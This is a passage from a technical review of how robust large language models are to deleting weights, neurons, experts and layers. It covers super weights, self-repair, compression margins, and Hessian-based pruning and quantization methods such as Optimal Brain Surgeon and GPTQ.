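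Yu and colleagues expected the attention sinks to disappear along with the super weight, but the sinks persisted while the model's quality collapsed. The sinks may have survived because a quarter of the massive activation remained after the deletion. If so, the loss of a sink can't have ruined Llama-7B, and an intact sink is no evidence that a model still works.

Massive activations could still be a side effect of the residual stream having to serve several purposes at once. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested this by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. Massive activations formed again inside the new channel, at a fixed coordinate on the first token. Penalizing the channel for using many coordinates made these activations larger. This suggests that massive activations have a function, although the models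 were small.

### How training produces them

Massive activations grow in a regular way. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted one type of curve to the ratio of the largest to the median activation in 188 layers of the Pythia models. The curve fitted closely but didn't explain what determines the activations' size or location.

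The location seems to depend on chance during training. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The three largest coordinates of the sink token were different in every model. In the model they followed in detail, the final top three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Between step 16,000 and the end, their share of the token's squared length grew from 55% to 99%.

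The size of the massive activation depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. When McClendon and colleagues continued training a 51-million-parameter model without weight decay, the general level of activation kept rising, but with weight decay it fell. When they trained the model with different amounts of decay, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the amount, so four times as much decay roughly halved the peak.

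A large activation survives only if the loss pushes the weights that produce it up at least as hard as weight decay pulls them down. The raw gradient is too weak by a factor of about 100. But AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way still produces a substantial step. After this division, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for random ones. This explains how large activations persist, but not why some survive to the end of training and others collapse. McClendon and colleagues measured this push in both groups, and the values overlapped.

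Yihong Chen and colleagues suggested in 2026 that training might favour large values because they reduce the gradient at the sink. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there, and the rescaling step reduces the accumulated gradient in proportion to the size of the sink token's vector. McClendon and colleagues zeroed individual coordinates and found that the gradient did vary in this way, but it depended on the size of the whole vector, to which the massive activation was only one of several contributors.

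### Critical neurons

Some models depend on a small group of values instead of a single one. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for what they call critical neurons. These are internal values, mostly outputs of down-projections, so holding one at zero has the same effect as deleting a row of weights.

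Researchers added noise to one short text 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their values changed. They then zeroed the neurons one at a time in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 neurons.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 → 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 → 3.9 million |
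| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 → 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 → 101 |

Three models of about 70 billion parameters then scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, GPQA, offers four options per question, so random answers would have scored about 25%. A score of zero means the models had stopped giving usable answers.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct collapsed only when all four critical neurons were zeroed, which raised its perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million. Zeroing any one of them left perplexity between 18.1 and 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9.

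This offers another explanation for why Subramanian and colleagues failed to damage some models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qin and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of both and found four critical neurons in each. If a single super weight in one of those neurons' rows were indispensable, deleting the whole row should have been disastrous, but it wasn't. These models may instead have several important weights that can compensate for one another, so deleting two of them would do little damage.

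### Super experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that very few experts produce the massive activations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, only three of 6,144 do, one in each of three successive early layers, and together they build up the activation in steps. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) applied the same criterion to different text and found the same three experts.

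Su and colleagues made the model skip these "super experts" whenever the router chose them. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 8.7 to 59.9, while skipping three random experts left it at 8.7. The model's average score on nine tests fell from 70.2% to 55.0%. The damage was much worse when the model had to reason at length before answering. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, and it typically repeated itself until it reached the maximum length.

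DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, has ten super experts. Skipping them lowered its MATH-500 score from 97.6% to 4.0% but raised its perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2, so perplexity alone would have badly understated the damage to long solutions.

Skipping the super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. In Llama-7B, by contrast, removing the super weight left the attention sinks and part of the massive activation in place. The super expert experiments also locate the sensitive part of the network much less precisely than the super weight experiments do, because in a model with 30 billion parameters and 6,144 experts, each expert can have up to about five million weights.

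### Why random noise does less harm than deletion

Qwen2.5-7B kept its scores when Chen and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.001 to every weight, yet other models collapse when a single weight is removed. Both can happen because noise this weak changes a super weight by only a small fraction of its value, while deletion removes it entirely. In OLMo-1B, the weights that Subramanian and colleagues tracked as super weights have an average size of 0.206. The noise would typically change such a weight by about 0.5%, and the massive activation would change by the same percentage because it is the product of the weight and its input. To cancel the weight, the noise would have to be more than 200 standard deviations from zero.

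Yu and colleagues tested changes between these extremes by multiplying the super weight by factors from 0 to 3. Deleting the weight (a factor of 0) lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing. But each of the four models they give figures for did slightly better than before at some factor above 1. Llama-7B improved from 70.1% to 70.5%, and Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral-7B improved by 0.1 points or less. Since they chose the best factor using the same tests, gains this small could be luck. The results still show that a super weight needn't have exactly its trained value. The rescaling step may be part of the reason, because a vector that one coordinate already dominates hardly changes direction when that coordinate grows.

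Noise also affects the other weights that leave the same neuron, and the neuron's huge activation multiplies those errors too. In OLMo-1B, the weights leaving a neuron form a column of the down-projection with 2,048 entries, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. With σ = 0.001, the errors in this column form a vector of length about 0.045, or 22% of the average super weight's magnitude. With σ = 0.005, the vector's length slightly exceeds that magnitude. This could be one reason models collapse as noise increases, but testing it would require an experiment that adds noise only to those columns.

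Even moderate changes to super weights can harm a model if the changes come from training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the super weights of OLMo-1B and froze everything else, those weights changed by about 8% on average and accuracy fell to chance.

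## What does redundancy protect against?

Llama-7B fails without its super weight, but it keeps nearly all its accuracy after losing 7,000 other large weights. A network can keep working after losing a part because the task doesn't need that part, because other parts already do much the same work, or because other parts change their output once it is gone. Researchers call this last response self-repair.

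### Spare parameters

Researchers test how many weights a model can lose by pruning it without retraining, so the remaining weights can't compensate for the missing ones. *Compressing LLMs* found that the Vicuna models' perplexity didn't worsen much until roughly half the weights were gone. Preliminary results in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) are similar. Removing the smallest 10 or 25% of the weights in Qwen2.5-3B's linear layers had little effect on its linguistic competence, but removing half began to degrade it.

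These limits apply to weights that a pruning method has identified as unimportant, not to an arbitrary half of a model's weights. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) shows how much the choice matters for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component. When its pruning method removed heads that seemed redundant on one task, either LAMBADA or predicting Wikipedia text, scores on that task held steady and sometimes rose. Removing heads at random instead lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on LAMBADA from 61.3% to 20.1%.

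The heads identified as redundant also differed between the two tasks. Removing either set made the models reproduce far less memorised text word for word, so parameters that are redundant for the task used to select them can still matter for other purposes.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In 2024, several groups tried removing whole layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn, then swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, and ran the altered models on a million tokens of text.

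Deleting or swapping layers outside the most sensitive ones left the model's top prediction unchanged for 72 to 95% of tokens. This figure, which Lad and colleagues call accuracy, measures agreement with the intact model, so a changed prediction lowers it even if the new prediction is correct. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. The GPT-2 models were also more robust than the Pythia models. One possible reason is that GPT-2's training used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Another is that a GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

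Skip connections explain much of this tolerance. If f₁ and f₂ are the updates that two successive layers compute, the residual stream h becomes:

| Network | Stream after both layers |
|---|---|
| Intact | h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h)) |
| Layer 1 deleted | h + f₂(h) |
| Layers swapped | h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h)) |

If each update is small compared with h, both layers receive nearly the same input in every row where they run. Deleting a layer then removes one term from the sum, and swapping the layers barely changes the sum. Without skip connections, the intact network would compute f₂(f₁(h)), and deleting layer 1 would give layer 2 a kind of input it never received in training.

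Lad and colleagues suspect that skip connections also affect what training produces. Data can pass through a layer or around it, so a 24-layer network contains about 17 million possible routes, and deleting one layer removes half of them. Training might therefore build many shallow subnetworks whose contributions add up, without depending strongly on any single route. The route count is only a loose guide, because layers are nonlinear and the routes interact.

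### How many layers can a model lose?

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed about a quarter of each model's parameters by deleting whole layers, again without retraining. They ranked the layers by "Block Influence", which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output. A layer that hardly turns the residual stream gets a low score, and they deleted the layers with the lowest scores. Here are their results on two multiple-choice tests and on XSum, where the model writes summaries of news articles:

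| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

(For Llama-2-13B, the introduction to *ShortGPT* gives an MMLU score of 52.2 after pruning, not 54.7.)

Removing a quarter of Llama-2-7B largely preserved its MMLU score but almost entirely eliminated its ability to summarise. Summaries, like code, need a long run of acceptable tokens, so a pruned model can fail at them even if 95% of its predictions match the intact model's.

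Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed still more layers in the same year. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (Thennal, Fischer and Biemann, 2024) reports that they cut models to as little as half their size with minimal effect on question answering. They dropped the later layers, except the last, and then fine-tuned the model briefly to "heal" it. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites another of their results, that Llama-2-70B kept a high MMLU score after losing 40% of its layers.

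Thennal and colleagues used language models to turn texts into vectors for search and classification. After 1,000 steps of training, models without their last 30% of layers performed about as well as intact ones. Cutting 80% of the layers lowered their best model's score only from 64.9 to 59.8. They could drop even the final layer because this task doesn't require predicting the next token.

Later work found that retraining doesn't restore all the abilities lost to layer pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that classification scores recover well, but that a gap in reasoning persists across several model families. Deficits in reasoning and arithmetic remained even after training on nearly 100 billion tokens. The 2024 results still hold for the tests they used, but those were mostly the kind of test on which performance drops least when layers are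 removed.

The order in which abilities fail may depend more on the abilities than on the type of damage. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, applied seven kinds of perturbation and compression to eight instruction-tuned models and scored them on 16 tasks. Fragility under random perturbation predicted which tasks and facts compression would remove first. After calibration on four tasks, the predictions for the other tasks' accuracy had a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 for a forecast that every task declines equally. Predictions based on fragility measured in other model families were almost as accurate. The errors are large, so the predictions give only a rough order of failure and can't be used to certify that a particular ability will survive.

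### Redundant by which test?

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests of whether layers perform the same function. The replacement test copies one layer's weights over another's, removing one of the two computations. The interchange test swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run. The score in both tests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's.

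If two layers pass the interchange test, their order hardly matters, but one may still be unable to replace the other. Garcia used both tests to choose layers to delete from two models of about eight billion parameters, then measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| How Garcia chose the three layers to delete | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange test | +10.2% | +40.3% |
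| Replacement test | +48.1% | +39.1% |
| SLEB, which rescores the layers after each deletion | +11.2% | +28.3% |
| Random choice | +17.2% | +40.4% |
| Block Influence | +20.3% | +489.5% |

In Qwen3-8B, the layers that looked most redundant by the replacement test were a worse choice than randomly chosen layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests picked different layers but did equally well, and neither beat the random choice. Each random figure comes from a single set of layers, so the comparisons with random choice are rough. The difference between the two tests in Qwen3-8B is better established because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

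Anyone who calls a layer redundant therefore has to specify the test. Lad and colleagues showed that a model still works when neighbouring layers are swapped, which is weaker than showing that it can do without either one. Men and colleagues measured how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, but even a small change can be essential to the output.

The Block Influence result for Llama-3.1-8B may not be a fair test of *ShortGPT*, though it looks like strong evidence against it. Garcia's ranking selected layers 2, 3 and 5, whereas Men and colleagues found most of the redundancy in the middle and later layers and considered the earliest ones critical, so the two rankings may not measure the same thing.

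Layers with similar functions can also have very different weights. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that layers 4 and 5 were the closest match in the network on the replacement test, and that deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%. Averaging the two layers' weights into one layer raised it by 677%. The layers overlap in what they compute, so this redundancy protects against losing a layer but not against mixing two layers' parameters.

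### Self-repair

Overlapping layers do the same work all the time, but some components contribute more only after another has failed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer while a model recalled a fact and found that a later attention layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so networks can develop this compensation without having parts randomly disabled during training.

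Researchers measure self-repair by comparing an attention head's direct effect with how much the correct token's logit falls when the head is removed. The direct effect is what the head adds to that logit through the residual stream, ignoring its influence on later components. If the logit falls by less than the direct effect, other components have made up the difference. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this for every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, using the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete, so removing them still changed the logit noticeably.

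Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its sources. Their prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The score is Mary's logit minus John's. Certain heads find the right name and raise this score, and Gupta and colleagues disabled them. If D is the direct contribution lost and H is the actual fall in the score, then

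H = D − R − B − N

where R comes from copy-suppression heads, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is a correction for the final rescaling step.

Copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the signal for that name weakens, they suppress it less, which partly offsets the loss. R is this drop in suppression rather than the activation of a spare component. In GPT-2 XL, disabling the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which R supplied 0.32 and B 0.51.

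The next table shows how the result varied across six Pythia models when each lost a direct contribution of roughly the same size.

| Model size | Direct contribution lost (D) | Fall in the score (H) | Share of the loss reaching the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | none |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | none |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | none |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
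| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

The three smallest models ended up with slightly higher scores than before, while the two largest repaired only about a third of the loss. One reason is that larger models had less suppression to release. Suppression lowered the score by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Repair still mattered in the largest model, where the fall grew from 0.58 to 1.02 logits when Gupta and colleagues held the copy-suppression heads and the main responding heads at their original outputs.

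These results don't establish the title's suggestion that larger models are more fragile overall. The experiment gave every model the same internal damage, but a given compression method may do less internal damage to a large model. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads of the 2.8-billion-parameter model to four bits, the drop was less than 0.5 logits even with 170 heads rounded together. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that, for a fixed amount of training data, quantization raises the loss less in larger models. The evidence on repair also covers only one task built from sentence templates, and the damage always spared the copy-suppression heads.

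### What has no backup

The first layer is the clearest exception to models' tolerance for losing a layer. When Lad and colleagues deleted it or swapped it with the second, the models spread their probability over very many tokens. The researchers regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so later layers lack usable input without it. On six benchmarks, Garcia found that GPT-2 Medium kept 96.6% of its original accuracy without layer 5 but 62.5% without the first layer.

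The last layer can be just as hard to replace when the model has to generate text. In Men and colleagues' tests, deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only the layer's attention component raised perplexity to 7.65, and deleting only its MLP block raised it to 12.35, so almost all the harm came from losing the MLP block. Men and colleagues regard that block as part of what turns the stream into a token. A super weight also has no adequate substitute, though it is a much smaller part of the model.

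Two parts that can each compensate for the loss of the other offer no protection if both are removed. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 2 and 3 had the lowest importance scores when layers were tested one at a time, but deleting both raised perplexity by 63%.

Skip connections also protect against missing updates much better than against wrong ones. Deleting a layer removes a term of ordinary size from the residual stream, but a corrupted weight can add a term of almost any size, which the skip connections then carry to every later layer. This is one way a random bit flip can, in rare cases, make a whole model collapse.

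### Does compression use up the margin?

If compression works by removing spare parts, a compressed model should have fewer left. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, tested this on models made by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". They disabled individual components while the models continued number sequences such as 1, 2, 3. The student DistilGPT2 depended much more on single heads than its teacher GPT-2:

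| What the disabled head does | Fall in GPT-2's score | Fall in DistilGPT2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the last position | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the latest number, to work out the next | 35% | 78% |

Averaged over components, the damage was four times as large in DistilGPT2 as in GPT-2, 2.7 times as large in DistilBERT as in BERT, and 2.6 times as large in a four-billion-parameter student of Llama-3.1-8B as in its teacher. Size alone explains part of the difference. DistilGPT2 has six layers and GPT-2 has twelve, so if each model spread the work evenly, each part of DistilGPT2 would do twice as much. This would explain only a twofold difference. The results are good evidence that the students have a smaller margin on this task, but they don't show how the students respond to noise or rounding.

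Pruned models can also have damage that ordinary tests miss. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Sumanathilaka, 2026) found that pruning can silence the group of components responsible for a behaviour, or invert the group's effect. Perplexity may rank a model with an inverted group as less damaged, and checking that the components are still there can wrongly suggest they work. Sumanathilaka argues that redundant computation could hide such damage until the inputs change or someone fine-tunes the model.

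Compression doesn't always leave a model close to failure, though. Men and colleagues deleted layers from a Llama-2-7B model already compressed by quantization. Deleting five of its 32 layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 11.42 but left its MMLU score unchanged at 43.2. Quantization keeps every layer, so it may leave much of the overlap between layers intact. MMLU is also one of the tests that layer removal affects least.

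Training on a lot of data may also reduce the margin. *Scaling Laws for Precision* found that quantization does more harm to models trained on more data, and *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that such models forget more when their parameters change by the same amount.

Deleting a layer can do more damage when other layers are already gone, which is the most direct sign that removal uses up a margin. Deleting layer 13 from the intact GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 6.5%. After Garcia had deleted layers 5 and 15, deleting layer 13 raised it by a further 9.4%.

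## How does the effect of one parameter depend on the others?

Single weights can depend on one another just as layers can, and the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian describe how. For two weights at a point where the slope is zero,

rise in loss ≈ ½H₁₁δ₁² + ½H₂₂δ₂² + H₁₂δ₁δ₂

The first two terms are the increases in loss from changing each weight alone. The last term, the coupling, adds to their sum or reduces it, depending on the signs of H₁₂ and the two changes.

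A hypothetical network with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how coupling arises. Both trained weights are 1, and the loss is half the average squared error. H₁₁ is the average of x₁², H₂₂ is the average of x₂², and H₁₂ is the average of x₁x₂. Suppose H₁₁ and H₂₂ are both 1, and the inputs usually rise and fall together, so that H₁₂ is 0.9. Because the loss is exactly quadratic, the formula holds even when a weight is deleted.

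Deleting the first weight (δ₁ = −1) raises the loss by 0.5 if the second stays fixed. Because the inputs are so similar, increasing the second weight by 0.9, to 1.9, compensates for most of the deletion, and the loss then rises by only 0.5 + 0.405 − 0.81 = 0.095. Deleting both weights raises the loss by 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.9, almost twice the sum of the increases from deleting each one separately.

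If the inputs usually move in opposite directions, the coupling is −0.9, and the two weights' contributions nearly cancel. Deleting one weight removes this cancellation and still raises the loss by 0.5, while deleting both raises it by only 0.1.

| | Coupling 0.9 | Coupling 0 | Coupling −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one weight, keep the other at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete one weight, let the other adjust | 0.095 (other becomes 1.9) | 0.5 (other stays at 1) | 0.095 (other becomes 0.1) |
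| Delete both weights | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The Hessian's trace is 2 in all three of these networks, and neither deleting weights one at a time nor measuring the average effect of random noise would distinguish them.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set every coupling between parameters to zero because the full Hessian was very difficult to compute at the time. Their network for reading handwritten digits had 2,578 parameters, so its Hessian had over six million entries. With the couplings set to zero, the predicted damage from deleting several weights is the sum of their separate scores, where weight i has the score ½Hᵢᵢθᵢ².

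The prediction agreed well with the actual loss until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that, the actual loss rose faster than predicted. Their two explanations were that the off-diagonal terms matter more as deletions accumulate, and that the quadratic approximation gets worse as the deleted parameters get larger. The first is plausible because there is an off-diagonal term for each pair of deleted parameters, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of deletions. Deleting 10 parameters involves 10 individual effects and 45 pairs, while deleting 800 involves 800 and 319,600.

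Optimal Brain Surgeon keeps the couplings and lets the remaining weights adjust. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derived the best adjustment after deleting weight q, and its cost:

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

cost = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. In the example with coupling 0.9, [H⁻¹]₁₁ is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, which gives the increase in loss of 0.095. If all couplings are zero, [H⁻¹]_qq equals 1/H_qq, and the increase in loss equals the Optimal Brain Damage score.

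The method recalculates the scores after each deletion, so it can detect a joint increase in loss that the first scores don't show. Deleting one weight raises the loss by 0.095 whether the coupling is 0.9 or −0.9. With coupling 0.9, this deletion raises the other weight to 1.9, and deleting that one too would add 1.805 to the loss. With coupling −0.9, it lowers the other weight to 0.1, and deleting that one would add only 0.005.

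Hassibi and Stork compared three pruning methods on a nine-weight network trained on XOR, a task where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to delete. After either of the first two deletions, the network couldn't learn the task even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusted the remaining weights, and the network then solved the task without retraining. When they trained the network from other starting points, the other two methods sometimes chose the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. In every problem they studied, many off-diagonal entries of the Hessian were about as large as the diagonal ones, although all their networks were tiny by current standards.

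### Compensating for rounding errors

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, applied the same kind of adjustment to rounding and made it fast enough for models with 175 billion parameters. GPTQ works on one layer at a time and tries to keep the layer's outputs close to the originals. If W is the weight matrix, Ŵ its rounded version and X the layer's inputs on some sample text, the aim is to minimise

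|WX − ŴX|²

Each row of W produces its own output, so weights in different rows don't affect each other's cost. All rows share the Hessian H = 2XXᵀ, whose entries are sums of products of inputs, much like the averages in the two-weight example. GPTQ rounds one weight at a time and then changes the weights in the same row that it hasn't yet rounded. If F is the set of unrounded weights, including the weight q that it is about to round, the update is

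δ_F = −((w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H_F⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H_F⁻¹)

where quant(w_q) is the nearest permitted value and H_F is the part of the Hessian that concerns F. This is the Optimal Brain Surgeon update with the rounding error in place of the whole weight.

Suppose both weights in the earlier example are 1.4, the coupling is 0.9, and the weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives 1 and 1, which increases the loss by 0.304. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 1 and compensates by raising the second by 0.36 to 1.76, which then rounds to 2. This increases the loss by only 0.044, about a seventh as much, even though the second weight ends up further from its original value.

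An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, chose a separate rounding order for each row, so it had to update an inverse Hessian for each one. GPTQ rounds all rows in the same order, so it updates one shared inverse once per column. GPTQ took about four hours on a single GPU to round OPT-175B, a language model from Meta. The following table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 for four OPT models.

| Model | Unrounded | 4 bits, nearest value | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, nearest value | 3 bits, GPTQ |
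|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.63 | 48.17 | 15.47 | 13,000 | 20.97 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | 3,400 | 11.61 |
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 110 | 9.55 | 6,100 | 14.16 |
| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |

Rounding to nearest and GPTQ used the same set of permitted values. Rounding to nearest makes the smallest possible change to each weight, yet at three bits it ruined all four models. GPTQ changed the weights more in total, but in a way that made the errors largely cancel in each layer's output.

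GPTQ accounts for couplings only within a row. It partly allows for earlier layers by computing each layer's inputs with those layers already rounded, but it doesn't minimise the loss of the whole model. *REAL-Q* (2026) credits it with establishing the dominant procedure for rounding weights in sequence, and describes newer methods that use information from the rest of the model. One of these, GuidedQuant, calculates its Hessian once, before rounding starts. *G²PTQ* (2026) argues that this Hessian becomes less accurate as the weights change, because the couplings depend on the weights.

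### Training only the most important weights

Subramanian and colleagues tried to adapt OLMo-1B efficiently by training only the few weights that matter so much. They used the ARC-Easy questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| What they trained | Number of trained values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super weights | 8,192 | about 25% |
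| Super weights and adjacent matrix entries | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Low-rank update of the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

The low-rank update is LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each matrix and so can change every entry at once. Training only super weights also reduced OLMo-7B to about 26%, but the random and low-rank runs on the down-projections used only OLMo-1B.

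Subramanian and colleagues argue that training isolated super weights breaks their relationships with the frozen weights around them, while LoRA coordinates changes across a layer. But training equally isolated weights at random positions raised accuracy, so isolation alone can't explain the collapse. Subramanian and colleagues also propose a feedback loop in which large activations cause large gradients, which cause large updates.

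A simpler possibility is that the learning rate was too high for these weights. AdamW rescales gradients, so a large gradient doesn't by itself produce a large step. But a step of normal size has a large effect if the weight multiplies a large activation. All runs used a learning rate of 0.0001 and made three passes through 2,251 questions in batches of 16. That is about 420 steps, so a weight could move by roughly 0.04. In three layers of a small Qwen model, Subramanian and colleagues measured outlier activations that averaged 41 to 52 times the typical size. If an activation is 50 times the typical size, moving the super weight it multiplies by 0.04 changes the output as much as moving an ordinary weight by 2.

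They report no runs at other learning rates. A low enough rate must avoid the collapse, since a rate of zero leaves accuracy at 60.7%. It is unknown whether training only the super weights could improve the model at any other learning rate.

The training curves don't establish whether overly large steps or overfitting caused the failures. In the run with about 36,900 values, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, as it often does when steps are too large. Training only super weights lowered the training loss while perplexity on other text exploded, which looks more like overfitting. Yet training the same number of values at 4,096 random positions, on the same questions, improved the model. Overfitting would therefore also have to depend on something particular to the super weights.

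Subramanian and colleagues predict from their theory that curvature grows with the square of the activation a weight multiplies, but the direct evidence on curvature is weak. They compared candidate super weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with random weights in the same matrices. The candidates' curvature was 2.5 times as high on average, but the median ratio was 0.86, so a typical candidate was no more sensitive than a random weight. The highest ratio was 74.5. These figures are consistent with a few weights being extremely sensitive, and those few could be enough to ruin a training run that used the same learning rate for every weight.

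It is also unclear which weights they trained. In describing the experiments, they say they ranked weights by magnitude across all the model's matrices, but in discussing limitations, they say they used the positions Yu and colleagues had found from activation spikes. A search for spikes over 1,000 passages found only 58 positions, so most of the 8,192 trained weights were probably chosen just for their magnitude. Some may also have been outside the down-projections, in which case the random positions weren't an exact comparison.

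The experiment shows that training the selected weights at this learning rate ruins OLMo-1B, while one run on randomly chosen weights did not. Repeating the experiment at several learning rates would test the simpler explanation, as would training the same large weights while freezing the two whose deletion makes the model collapse.

Another experiment shows how well weights can replace one another during training. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 positions that LoRA had changed most in OLMo-1B, then trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary LoRA.

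### Joint and summed damage in language models

Lists of important parameters usually come from testing or scoring them one at a time in the intact model. Even weak couplings can make such scores misleading for a large group. If k weights each cost 0.5 to delete and every pair has coupling c, deleting them all costs

(k/2) × (1 + (k − 1)c)

For 1,000 weights and a coupling of 0.01, the joint effect is about 5,500, while the separate effects add up to 500. If the couplings have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the joint effect is typically within about 1.4% of the sum. Adding up separate scores can therefore work well for randomly chosen parameters but fail for parameters that serve the same function.

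*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on the task of working out whether Mary or John receives the drink. It removed eleven attention heads, made up of those that retrieve the name and their backups. Removing all eleven together reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name by 1.30, from an original 2.57, while the effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.67. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects.

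The heads that look most important for a task may even be unnecessary. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In GPT-2 Large, disabling the five heads whose behaviour best matched induction removed 3.6% of the model's gain from repeated patterns. Disabling the rest of a connected group of 184 heads removed all of it, while disabling random sets of 184 heads removed about 24%.

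MLP blocks can overlap in function too. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that one early block in GPT-2 small partly compensates for two others on a task about the order of years, so each side matters more when the other is removed. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) also found that joint effects differed from the sum of individual effects in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but measured this in only a few cases.

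These experiments disabled whole heads or blocks, so they don't measure coupling between individual weights. The closest evidence at a finer scale is that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct collapsed after losing all four critical neurons, although losing any one of them alone had little effect.

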